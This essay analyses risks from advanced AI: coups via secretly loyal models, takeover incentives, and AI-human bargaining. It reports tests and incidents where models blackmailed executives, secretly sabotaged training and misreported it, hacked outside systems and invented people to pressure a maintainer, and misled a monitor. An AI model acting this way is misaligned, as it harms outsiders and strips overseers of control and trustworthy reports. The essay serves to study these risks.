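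These games don't measure the probability that a government with AI advisers would start a nuclear war. The players had no families, no cities and no generals who might object, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. In Rivera's games, a language model also wrote the account of what happened after each move. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, considers this dangerous because a model's words then determine both what a player attempts and what happens in the game. He thinks nobody should use such games to guide policy without an auditable safety case, but that they are useful for finding out how AI advisers fail. The games have shown that a model can look restrained in testing and behave very differently once somebody gives it a goal or a deadline. This matters for real command because a crisis usually involves both.

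### Small groups and the means of mass killing

A dozen people who want to kill millions have fewer colleagues who might stop them than a government does, but such groups have mostly lacked the skill. Clarke and Whittlestone warn that AI could make it easier for people with little expertise to engineer dangerous pathogens. One of their examples of a global catastrophe is a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions. Because a contagious pathogen spreads from person to person, the size of the group that released it would hardly limit the number of deaths.

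A hypothetical calculation shows why skill matters. Suppose one person in a hundred million, or about 80 people worldwide, would kill everyone if they could. If one person in 100,000 has the necessary training, the chance that any of the 80 has it is below one in a thousand. If AI gave one person in ten the equivalent of that training, about eight of the 80 would have it. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who want to kill everyone may be unusually bad at science or unusually determined to learn it.

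A group that knew how to make a biological weapon would still need materials and a place to work, and its members would have to avoid infecting themselves or attracting attention. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the 1990s failed. Its worst attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed more than a dozen people. This may show that mass killing is difficult even for experts, or that the cult might have killed more people with better advice. Both readings seem fair, and on either one the risk depends on how much of the practical difficulty good advice can remove.

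AI could also help small groups break into computers. Rendall and colleagues call it a potent tool for undermining cyber defences, though they think it could strengthen them too. AI agents have already broken into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, and a gang with little money might do the same with cheap open models. An attack that shut down hospitals or power stations could kill people, but most criminals want money and have no reason to kill on a large scale.

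It is hard to see how hacking alone could kill a tenth of humanity, but it would be far more dangerous against an automated army. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a cyberattack, unlike a bombing raid, can give the attacker control of the enemy's forces.

### Machines in place of soldiers and officials

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or just one, seize control of their own country, even if it is an established democracy.

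They mainly argue that even dictators depend on other people to carry the guns, run the ministries and keep the economy going, and that these people can refuse. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and other workers under one person's control.

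This could happen openly. Suppose an army is hurrying to replace soldiers with robots as war approaches. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The engineers train them to follow both the law and the president, but never decide what they should do when the two conflict. The president then gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

A coup could also be prepared in secret. The head of an AI company might replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to the one after it. Years later the army would buy machines that passed every test but would obey him. Someone with much better AI than everybody else could skip these steps and either hack the army's robots or build a private force. A coup wouldn't require control of the whole army, since past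 coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

Forethought is describing AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and most of these routes also require armies to have adopted robots that can fully replace soldiers. That leaves time to prepare, though perhaps not much if AI research speeds up. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a company could gain power without intending to, if a government comes to depend on its AI for critical operations.

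Davidson and his colleagues want AI companies to:

- train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups
- check them for hidden loyalties
- adopt security that binds senior executives as well as junior staff
- share their strongest systems with several independent parties.

Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure nobody can command enough of it to stage a coup. They should also avoid putting all advanced AI into one central project unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

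Rulers have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander could overthrow them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies this idea to computing and adds that division helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Five suppliers whose robots all run on the same company's model would offer no more of this protection than a single supplier.

One objection is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could first remove the safeguards. Forethought accepts this danger, but replies that no one person could remove all of them and that many leaders would never try without a clear opportunity. Sharing access to the strongest AI also conflicts with guarding against the previous danger, because each additional group with access makes a coup harder but a theft or leak more likely. Sharing only with selected institutions, as proposed, reduces this conflict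 without removing it. Generals may also not want robots that judge for themselves whether an order is legal, since such robots could refuse good orders too.

Some coups have killed nobody. The fear is about what comes afterwards, when a ruler no longer needs anyone's consent and no soldier can refuse to shoot. People's refusal to kill has been an unreliable protection, since several dictators of the last century found enough willing people to kill millions, but none of them killed close to a tenth of humanity. To kill that many, the new ruler would have to dominate much of the world and want most of the people there dead. Davidson and his colleagues think such dominance is possible if the coup happens in the country with the best AI, but few usurpers have wanted to kill on that scale.

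### When the weapon decides

The more a weapon decides for itself, the less human orders explain what it does. A general's order to strike a particular bridge explains why the bridge was hit, but an order for a swarm of drones to hold the border explains much less about why they fired on one truck and let another pass. In an extreme case, it would be false to say that humans carried out the attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.

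The usual reply is that people chose to delegate the decision, sometimes precisely in order to give up control. Payne cites experiments suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system would carry it out, because people have less power to call it off. A government that automated its missiles for that purpose could hardly deny responsibility for a launch. Critch and Russell similarly classify harms by whether the people who built the AI meant it to hurt anyone. If they did, and they worked for a state, the harm counts as state weaponization, however much the machine decided.

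The reply is convincing about blame, but it explains less well why the killing happened. Payne gave his three models the same countries and arsenals. One escalated steadily to the brink, one was erratic, and one held back until it faced a deadline. Governments that delegated in the same way, but to different models, could therefore get different wars. Delegation also may not be much of a choice. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes officials who keep signing the orders while machines determine which options they see.

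A usurper who relies on a robot army takes the biggest risk of this kind. Davidson and his colleagues write that if the machines were only pretending to be loyal, the coup might succeed for a while, until the machines took power. By then he would have no human soldiers to fight them.

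## Would superhuman machines want power over people?

Robots would need a reason to fake loyalty to a usurper, and people who fear an AI takeover think almost any goal could give them one. Here, a machine wants power if it chooses plans partly because it predicts that they will give it power. This argument doesn't require machines to have feelings.

### From ordinary goals to power

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that humanity will permanently lose power to AI by 2100, perhaps by going extinct. He thinks it will be practically possible by then to build AI that could disempower humanity, and that someone will build it because the incentives are strong and rivals will struggle to agree to hold back. He argues that some powerful systems will be misaligned, because aligning AI with its designers' goals looks technically hard and many groups may build such systems. Disempowering humanity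 would help with a wide range of misaligned goals, so he expects misaligned systems to try it.

He assumes that if a machine can disempower humanity and tries to, it will succeed. But a system capable of defeating humanity might still fail if other AI systems with different goals interfered.

Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that agents with very different goals would seek power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. For example, a machine that designs bridges and a machine that sells shoes would both get more done with more computers and money, and both would stop getting anything done if someone switched them off.

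The argument also requires capable machines to have goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leading companies are deliberately building agents, systems that plan and act on their own. The paper treats this as a choice and proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything. If it worked, superhuman machines wouldn't need goals. But agents can do jobs that Scientist AI couldn't, so some companies would probably build them anyway.

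Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which training can produce the wrong goal. The designers may specify the goal badly, as King Midas did with his wish. Or they may specify it well, but the system learns a different goal that also fits the training examples. A delivery robot trained in buildings where every exit has a green sign might learn to head for green signs instead of exits, and nobody would notice until it worked in a building with red exit signs.

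A machine might also come to value the reward signal itself. Its best strategy would then be to seize control of whatever delivers the reward, if it could, and stop people from taking control back.

Critics answer that today's language models mostly do what people mean, even when the instructions are vague. Dung replies that a clever machine would understand human values but might not adopt them. If it learned to seek human approval, it might eventually find deceiving people easier than pleasing them. Critics also expect each generation of AI to help align the next. That could work only if the early generations are trustworthy, and Ord's fear that one misaligned system could corrupt its successors applies here too.

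Dung's prediction is most convincing for a machine that acts as a single agent and cares nothing about people. He accepts that the outcome is hard to predict unless both conditions hold. A machine that cared even slightly about human freedom might leave people alone if doing so barely interfered with its other goals.

### When a takeover would be worth trying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions a machine would have to meet to choose a takeover. It must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must consider seizing power as an option. It must also care about results in the world over a period long enough to take power and then use it. Finally, the attempt must look better to the machine than its alternatives.

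That comparison has five parts. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover would succeed, *S* the value of success to the machine, and *F* the value of a failed attempt. Let *B* be the value of its best option that leaves people in charge, and *I* the strength of its objections to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. If the machine maximises expected value, it will try when

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *B*

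The values in the table are invented, with *S* = 100 throughout.

| The machine | *F* | *B* | *I* | It tries if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, with no scruples | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Ambitious, but failure would be very bad for it | −100 | 10 | 0 | 55% |
| Ambitious, but strongly opposed to lying and killing | 0 | 10 | 80 | 90% |
| Nearly satisfied with ordinary work, with no scruples | 0 | 95 | 0 | 95% |
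| Nearly satisfied, with mild scruples | 0 | 95 | 10 | It never tries |

At even odds of success, only the first machine would try to take power. Carlsmith's main point is that the classic arguments for AI risk assume much better odds. In those arguments, the machine is so powerful that it would almost certainly succeed, by any of many routes. The consequences of failure then hardly matter. Neither do most scruples, because a machine that refuses to lie can choose a route that doesn't require lying. Such a machine would try if it preferred success even slightly to its best alternative.

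In an example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine whose task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it really made one. It gains almost nothing from this, but taking over requires almost no effort.

If a machine had worse odds of taking over and fewer ways to try, developers would have more ways to prevent an attempt. If it could succeed only by hacking data centres or deceiving people, for example, training that made it even roughly averse to both might be enough. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems at this stage could help make later ones safe. But the assumption that takeover would be easy may be true of superhuman machines. Their goals would then have to be nearly perfect, or at least include a firm preference for leaving people in charge.

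### A drive that machines never evolved

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think the fear that machines would seek power confuses intelligence with the drive to dominate. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that people link the two because intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is a means of pursuing goals and doesn't create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but machines didn't evolve that way, so they don't need the instinct and can serve whatever goals people set.

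Zador and LeCun support this with the example of Asian elephants. The females are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun infer that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also note that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. They accept that AI may change warfare, and that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a world war, but they expect the robots to stay under human command.

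Intelligence alone does not create a wish to rule, but a machine could seek power without one because power is useful for many other goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A shipping company may buy a port because it helps the business. Likewise, a machine might seize a power station because its work needs electricity and people could cut off the supply. Elephants' lack of interest in ruling is poor evidence about such machines, since an elephant has little use for more power than it already has.

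Machines might also pick up something like the evolved drive from people, since language models learn from human writing. Bengio and colleagues warn that even ordinary human self-preservation could be dangerous in a machine with superhuman abilities. This may already have happened. Claude resorted to blackmail in tests, and Anthropic concluded that the behaviour originally came from online text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says it has eliminated the behaviour in newer models. If Anthropic is right on both points, Zador and LeCun underestimated how easily machines could acquire such a drive, but they may have been right that people can choose to leave it out.

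### How far ahead would they look?

Someone who agrees with Zador and LeCun could accept all this and still doubt that machines will have goals that make power useful. A robot with five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from trying to take over the world if it can't succeed in that time. Instrumental convergence is a serious threat mainly when goals are open-ended and extend far enough into the future.

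Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the classic arguments. Companies will want AI that can make money over the next year, so it must care about results a year away, but that doesn't mean it will care about the next million years. The claim that most possible goals would favour seizing power doesn't help much either. As the researcher Ben Garfinkel has pointed out, most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this doesn't show that a particular car won't work. Engineers choose how to arrange the parts, so the analogy is reassuring only if developers can choose a machine's goals about as reliably, and Dung thinks they can't.

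The necessary time horizon also depends on how fast the machine could act. If it could take over within a month, a goal that lasted a year would leave plenty of time to use the power. And people will probably give machines open-ended goals on purpose. For example, a company might tell its AI to keep profits growing, with no end date.

Carlsmith's framework also covers smaller grabs for power, such as resisting shutdown or escaping from the developer's computers. A goal that lasts a few hours may be enough to motivate these, so researchers can look for them in existing systems.

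### Experiments in invented workplaces

In 2025 Anthropic tested how models from several developers would behave as office agents in a fictional company. In one scenario, the model was assigned to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from company emails that the firm was adopting a global perspective, that a newer model would replace it immediately, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. To discourage milder responses, the researchers told the model that the decision-makers were unavailable and that contacting them wouldn't change their minds.

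The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios. The lowest blackmail rate in Fortune (2025) is 79%, for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version, the model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most models cancelled it when they faced replacement and their goal also conflicted with the executive's plans. Anthropic called that version "extremely contrived".

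We can infer little from these rates about how often such behaviour would occur in a normal office. In Carlsmith's terms, the researchers had made the model's best harmless option nearly worthless, and its inbox contained material it could use for blackmail. Anthropic said in the study, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. The tests did show that safety training could fail badly when a model's goal and its continued operation were both under threat.

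Later tests drew similar doubts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes an invented scenario in which Claude kept warning about a safety problem after a simulated Anthropic chief executive told it to stop. The lead researcher maintained that the findings expose serious gaps in control and accountability. Many people would approve of what Claude did, but a machine that is willing to disobey its superiors may also do so when it is wrong.

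Newer models still do this in tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory. The model's team was about to train another AI in a way that would suppress that AI's ability to report on its own internal states, and the project leader had overruled the model's objection. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the training ineffective and reported that it had gone normally. It confessed only when the leader asked detailed questions.

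Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In 12 runs, it mentioned in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. In 2 to 13 of its 20 runs, each model stopped or changed the work without permission and told the team. Lynch and colleagues had searched for a scenario that would produce failures, so these numbers don't show how common the behaviour is.

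Gemini's apparent aim was to protect another AI, and it gained no money, computing power or authority. The experiment is therefore evidence that models can act on aims that conflict with their instructions, but weaker evidence that those aims lead them to seek power.

An earlier experiment gives more reason to worry about where such aims come from. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which a model training on realistic programming tasks began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. Bad habits learned on a narrow task had apparently spread to the model's behaviour well beyond it.

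### Incidents on the real internet

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One of those runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the other nine were among 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5.

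In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents used what it had left behind. UK AISI found no resulting harm but warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

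Anthropic's own tests did cause harm. Its models were supposed to attack imaginary targets without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them online, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents:

- Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then broke into a security company's database.
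- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports that the company found no recent case of a model breaking through the boundary of a test environment that used its containment tools. Most of these agents got out because people had left them a way onto the internet. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are an important exception because they got online without permission.

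Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude ran unauthorised commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and got data that should have required a fee or an access code. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while practising tasks on random web pages. The police found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the model's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms. The incident looks more like a careless mistake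 than part of a scheme to gain power.

Lynch and colleagues recount an incident in which an AI agent tried to coerce a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library. After he rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Seeking power or finishing the task?

Anthropic found no sign that the agents in its four incidents had goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. UK AISI likewise concluded that its agent was trying to solve the exercise, though it also found cooperation and deception. In the October cases, Anthropic saw mostly "persistence", its word for working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task can't be completed as given. None of these accounts describes an agent that gathered power to use after its task was over.

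This explanation fits the Hugging Face incident less well, because those agents organised themselves and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. But an agent determined to finish a task also has a reason to hide from anyone who might stop it.

A more innocent explanation is that the models thought everything was simulated. Anthropic favoured this view in July, but later decided that Claude's interpretation of the evidence had been biased. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for the British incident by recreating the situation without internet access. They edited the model's notes to include up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

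When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They call this "motivated reasoning" because its bad arguments always supported continuing. Anthropic's version of the experiment, based on a different incident, was slightly more encouraging because Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

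Reasoning of this kind can also mislead the systems that watch for bad behaviour. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

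| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or the limits of the task |
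| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same attitude might overcome the obstacles. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were real.

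The rates also depend heavily on the exercise. When Anthropic recreated its own Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That exercise had no permitted solution, which may have made rule-breaking more likely. In Anthropic's tests, too, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

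Overall, the incidents look much more like machines going too far to complete tasks than machines seeking power for its own sake. This fits Zador and LeCun's view that machines have no inborn urge to dominate, but it fits much less well with their prediction that machines will stay under our command.

The incidents also illustrate instrumental convergence on a small scale. During Anthropic's exercise, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, set up accounts, and used other people's credentials, because each step would help it finish its task. Its goal was narrow, and the runs in those incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The incidents are strong evidence that current systems will sometimes seek resources and ignore limits when a task is hard, but not that these systems have the long-term goals that would make ruling people useful.

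An agent would give much stronger evidence of power-seeking if it abandoned its task to keep the access it had gained, or hid resources for a later, unrelated purpose. But a superhuman machine could be dangerous without such motives. If it had the persistence of Mythos 5 and instructions to keep a company profitable indefinitely, it would always have more work to do, and anyone able to switch it off would be an obstacle.

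## Would people and machines fight or make a deal?

A machine that wants more computing power, or a promise that nobody will switch it off, could offer people something in return instead of attacking them, just as a company that wants to build a road across a farmer's field usually offers to buy the land. As with states, fighting would destroy part of what the two sides were fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing on a split. Conflicting goals would therefore lead to war only if something also prevented a deal.

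The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that people and AI may lack much of what helps states reach a deal. He considers only machines that are roughly as powerful as humans, have goals that conflict with ours, and can anticipate what others will do. Much weaker machines would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants. The machines wouldn't need a government of their own, because the war could be a civil war or a guerrilla campaign by loosely coordinated systems in a country with weak institutions.

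### Why a deal might fail

Rivals can miss a deal that would suit both if they disagree about who would win a war. Goldstein thinks people and machines are especially likely to disagree because AI is hard to measure, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. No such war has happened, and one might take place largely inside computer networks, so the outcome would be hard to predict. But both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds, so he gives further reasons for disagreement: machines may analyse evidence differently, either side may bluff, and many people may assume that AI will always be a docile servant and so see no need to bargain.

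AI's growing power is a harder problem, because people can't count on a machine to keep today's bargain once it is much stronger. Goldstein expects AI to gain power partly in jumps, since new abilities sometimes appear suddenly in larger models and AI may speed up its own improvement. Rivals may be able to adjust their bargain step by step if power shifts gradually, but they can't do this during a jump.

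Some of the most likely disputes would also be about power itself. Letting a machine improve itself even a little would strengthen its position in the next negotiation, while accepting an off-switch would weaken it. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, which gives whoever gets it an advantage in every later dispute.

His remaining worry is that a war between people and AI systems might be hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that wars stay limited when both sides recognise the same stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the safety of their own cities.

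This better explains why a war might become total than why it would start. Machines also have more to lose than it implies. Data centres, power stations and chip factories are in particular places, and people could offer to spare them. Goldstein himself suggests publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a computing cluster, and giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica. A territory would create a border for both sides to respect, but also give the machines a base.

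### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the problem as a simple game between people and misaligned machines, in which each player can attack the other or leave it alone. They define an attack broadly. People attack a machine if they delete it, retrain it or take total control of it, even if they use no violence in the usual sense. A machine attacks people if it tries to stop them from pursuing their goals, most likely by killing them or permanently disempowering them.

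| | People attack | People leave the machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines attack** | 1,000 each | Machines 5,000, people 0 |
| **Machines leave people alone** | Machines 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the machines get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people don't attack, the machines get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore the machines' best choice whatever people do, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Any numbers in the same order would give the same result.

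Current law helps create this situation. An AI system is its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it at will, and the police would probably help if the system resisted. The developer also has a reason to do so, because a system that shares 40% of the developer's goals is worth less than one that shares 80%. The system has no spare time or money of its own, so it can't offer to use those to pursue its own goals. Threatening to punish it for fighting back would achieve little, since it already expects to lose everything.

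The game depends on the assumption that each side does better by attacking. If war were so destructive that a successful attacker got only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible and say they chose this version partly because it is the hardest to escape.

The obvious remedy is to give machines a right not to be deleted. People could still make them work almost all the time, but would have to treat them a little better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a machine with this right gets 1,500 if it obeys, and the people who exploit it get 3,500. The machine would get only 1,000 by fighting, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so the machine obeys and people keep exploiting it.

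This peace is fragile. The machine must get more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a successful attack had been worth 3,999 in the original game, no right of this kind could prevent a war. People would also have to provide for the machine's comfort, and could take the right away whenever it became too burdensome. A machine that expected this would have a reason to attack first.

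### How trade could change the result

Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue. A machine could, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Without a contract, whoever delivered first could end up with nothing, and without property rights, anyone could take the machine's earnings. If the machine couldn't sue people for damaging it, customers could get its work by threatening to destroy it.

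The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to fight, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a sale of computing time. In the model, each side gains 3 from each such trade, compared with 5,000 for winning everything. A side can win everything only once but can keep trading indefinitely, and after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001.

Trading is then the best choice for each side if it expects the other to trade too. If it expects an attack, attacking is still better, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before machines are dangerous. People would then be sacrificing some control over systems they could easily dominate, which is a more believable sign of peaceful intentions than a promise.

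Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is too optimistic. If each trade is worth *d* times as much as the one before it, with *d* below 1, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − *d*). That is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. A side that traded every day could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace, but a side that traded once a month could discount it by only 0.7% a year. A small risk that trade would end has the same effect as impatience. The numbers are invented, but whatever numbers are used, trade has to be large or frequent compared with what a conqueror would gain, and both sides have to expect it to last.

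There is fairly good evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. People generally remain useful to each other, but it is less clear that they would remain useful to superhuman machines.

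People and machines might make a deal because of comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge 300 dollars. The lawyer is faster, but she should still hire the accountant, because she can earn 500 dollars in that half hour. Similarly, a machine that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, because controlling a robot would use chips it needs for something more valuable.

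A deal works only if people don't use up whatever the machine is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein admit that a machine short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either, because a person's work might be worth something to the machine but less than it costs to feed and house that person.

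### Machines too weak to win

The researcher Matthew Barnett expects misaligned machines to choose between hiding their goals, trying to escape, and asking for more freedom while they are still too weak to take over. If they had no legal way to pursue their goals, deception might be their best option. But a machine that wanted paperclips and could own property could earn money and buy them. Stealing them would risk imprisonment or deactivation, which would mean fewer paperclips. Under Carlsmith's condition for attempting a takeover, legal rights would raise the value of the machine's best peaceful option.

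His critics reply that some machines will gain by breaking the law, whatever it allows. A machine that can own property may get many paperclips, but one that can also secretly start a pandemic and profit from the chaos may get more. The terms of a compromise could also get worse as machines grow stronger. People might give up a little to avoid an attack, then much more, until the machines offered them only a painless death.

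Barnett answers that people with very different values live together peacefully because institutions give them more to lose than to gain from crime. He also thinks that as people lost power, they would matter less to the machines' plans, so the machines would have less reason to harm them. His argument is convincing for a machine that would probably lose a fight and doesn't expect that to change soon. But a machine that expects to be unbeatable next year could keep the peace only until then.

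### Would machines respect the property of people who don't work?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi drops the assumption that machines will want human labour. He imagines people living on income from land and shares while machines do all the work. The machines could take everything, but he thinks they would be afraid to set a precedent for seizing property.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where property is worth about a trillion dollars, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it, and would easily win if Alaskans fought back. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next and have less reason to work or invest. He compares this to Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February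 2026, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The First World War and a civil war also damaged the economy, so the seizures didn't cause the whole decline.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why machines would extend this protection to people who produced nothing. If machines took property only from the useless, he said, every useful machine would still feel safe. Assadi replied that if AI keeps improving, each generation of machines can expect newer systems to make it obsolete, and will want to keep its savings when that happens.

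That answer requires obsolete machines to keep existing and to care about their savings. It also fails if upgrades keep the same machines useful indefinitely. Assadi considered this possibility and asked why people couldn't keep upgrading themselves too. Filan replied that AI systems may be much easier to upgrade than people.

The most serious objection to Assadi's argument is that machines could agree to take property only from humans, because the line between machines and people would be easy to recognise. He replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to wars of extermination, and that alliances might include both people and machines. He thinks denying machines rights would make the division more dangerous, since slave revolts have sometimes led to massacres of free people.

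He also doubts that machines' superior ability to cooperate would be enough to exclude people. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his ice cream. But they share a legal system that protects him, and it is unclear whether machines would preserve such a system.

His historical cases suggest that exclusion can work. When the United States drove the Cherokees from their land in the 19th century, settlers still trusted their own property rights. Assadi argues that the removal hurt the United States because it made other tribes less willing to believe American offers, which worsened later wars. But their distrust mattered because they could still fight. If machines took everything from everybody at once, there might be no group of humans left to punish them.

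Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if one system quickly surpassed everyone else, since it would have no other machines to worry about. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5 to 10%. That estimate now looks low, because he last edited the essay in January 2026, before most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research appeared. He also thinks machines would be more likely to take human property if a powerful AI society emerged suddenly than if many kinds of AI gradually joined the existing economy.

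### How distrust could start the fight

People can also make a machine more likely to fight by threatening to switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a machine that gains 1 unit of value for every step of time it runs. At each step there is a chance *p* that people will switch it off for good. It can take over at a one-time cost *C*, after which nobody can stop it. A factor γ measures its patience: at γ = 0.99, a unit gained one step later is worth 99% as much. Its gain from confronting people is

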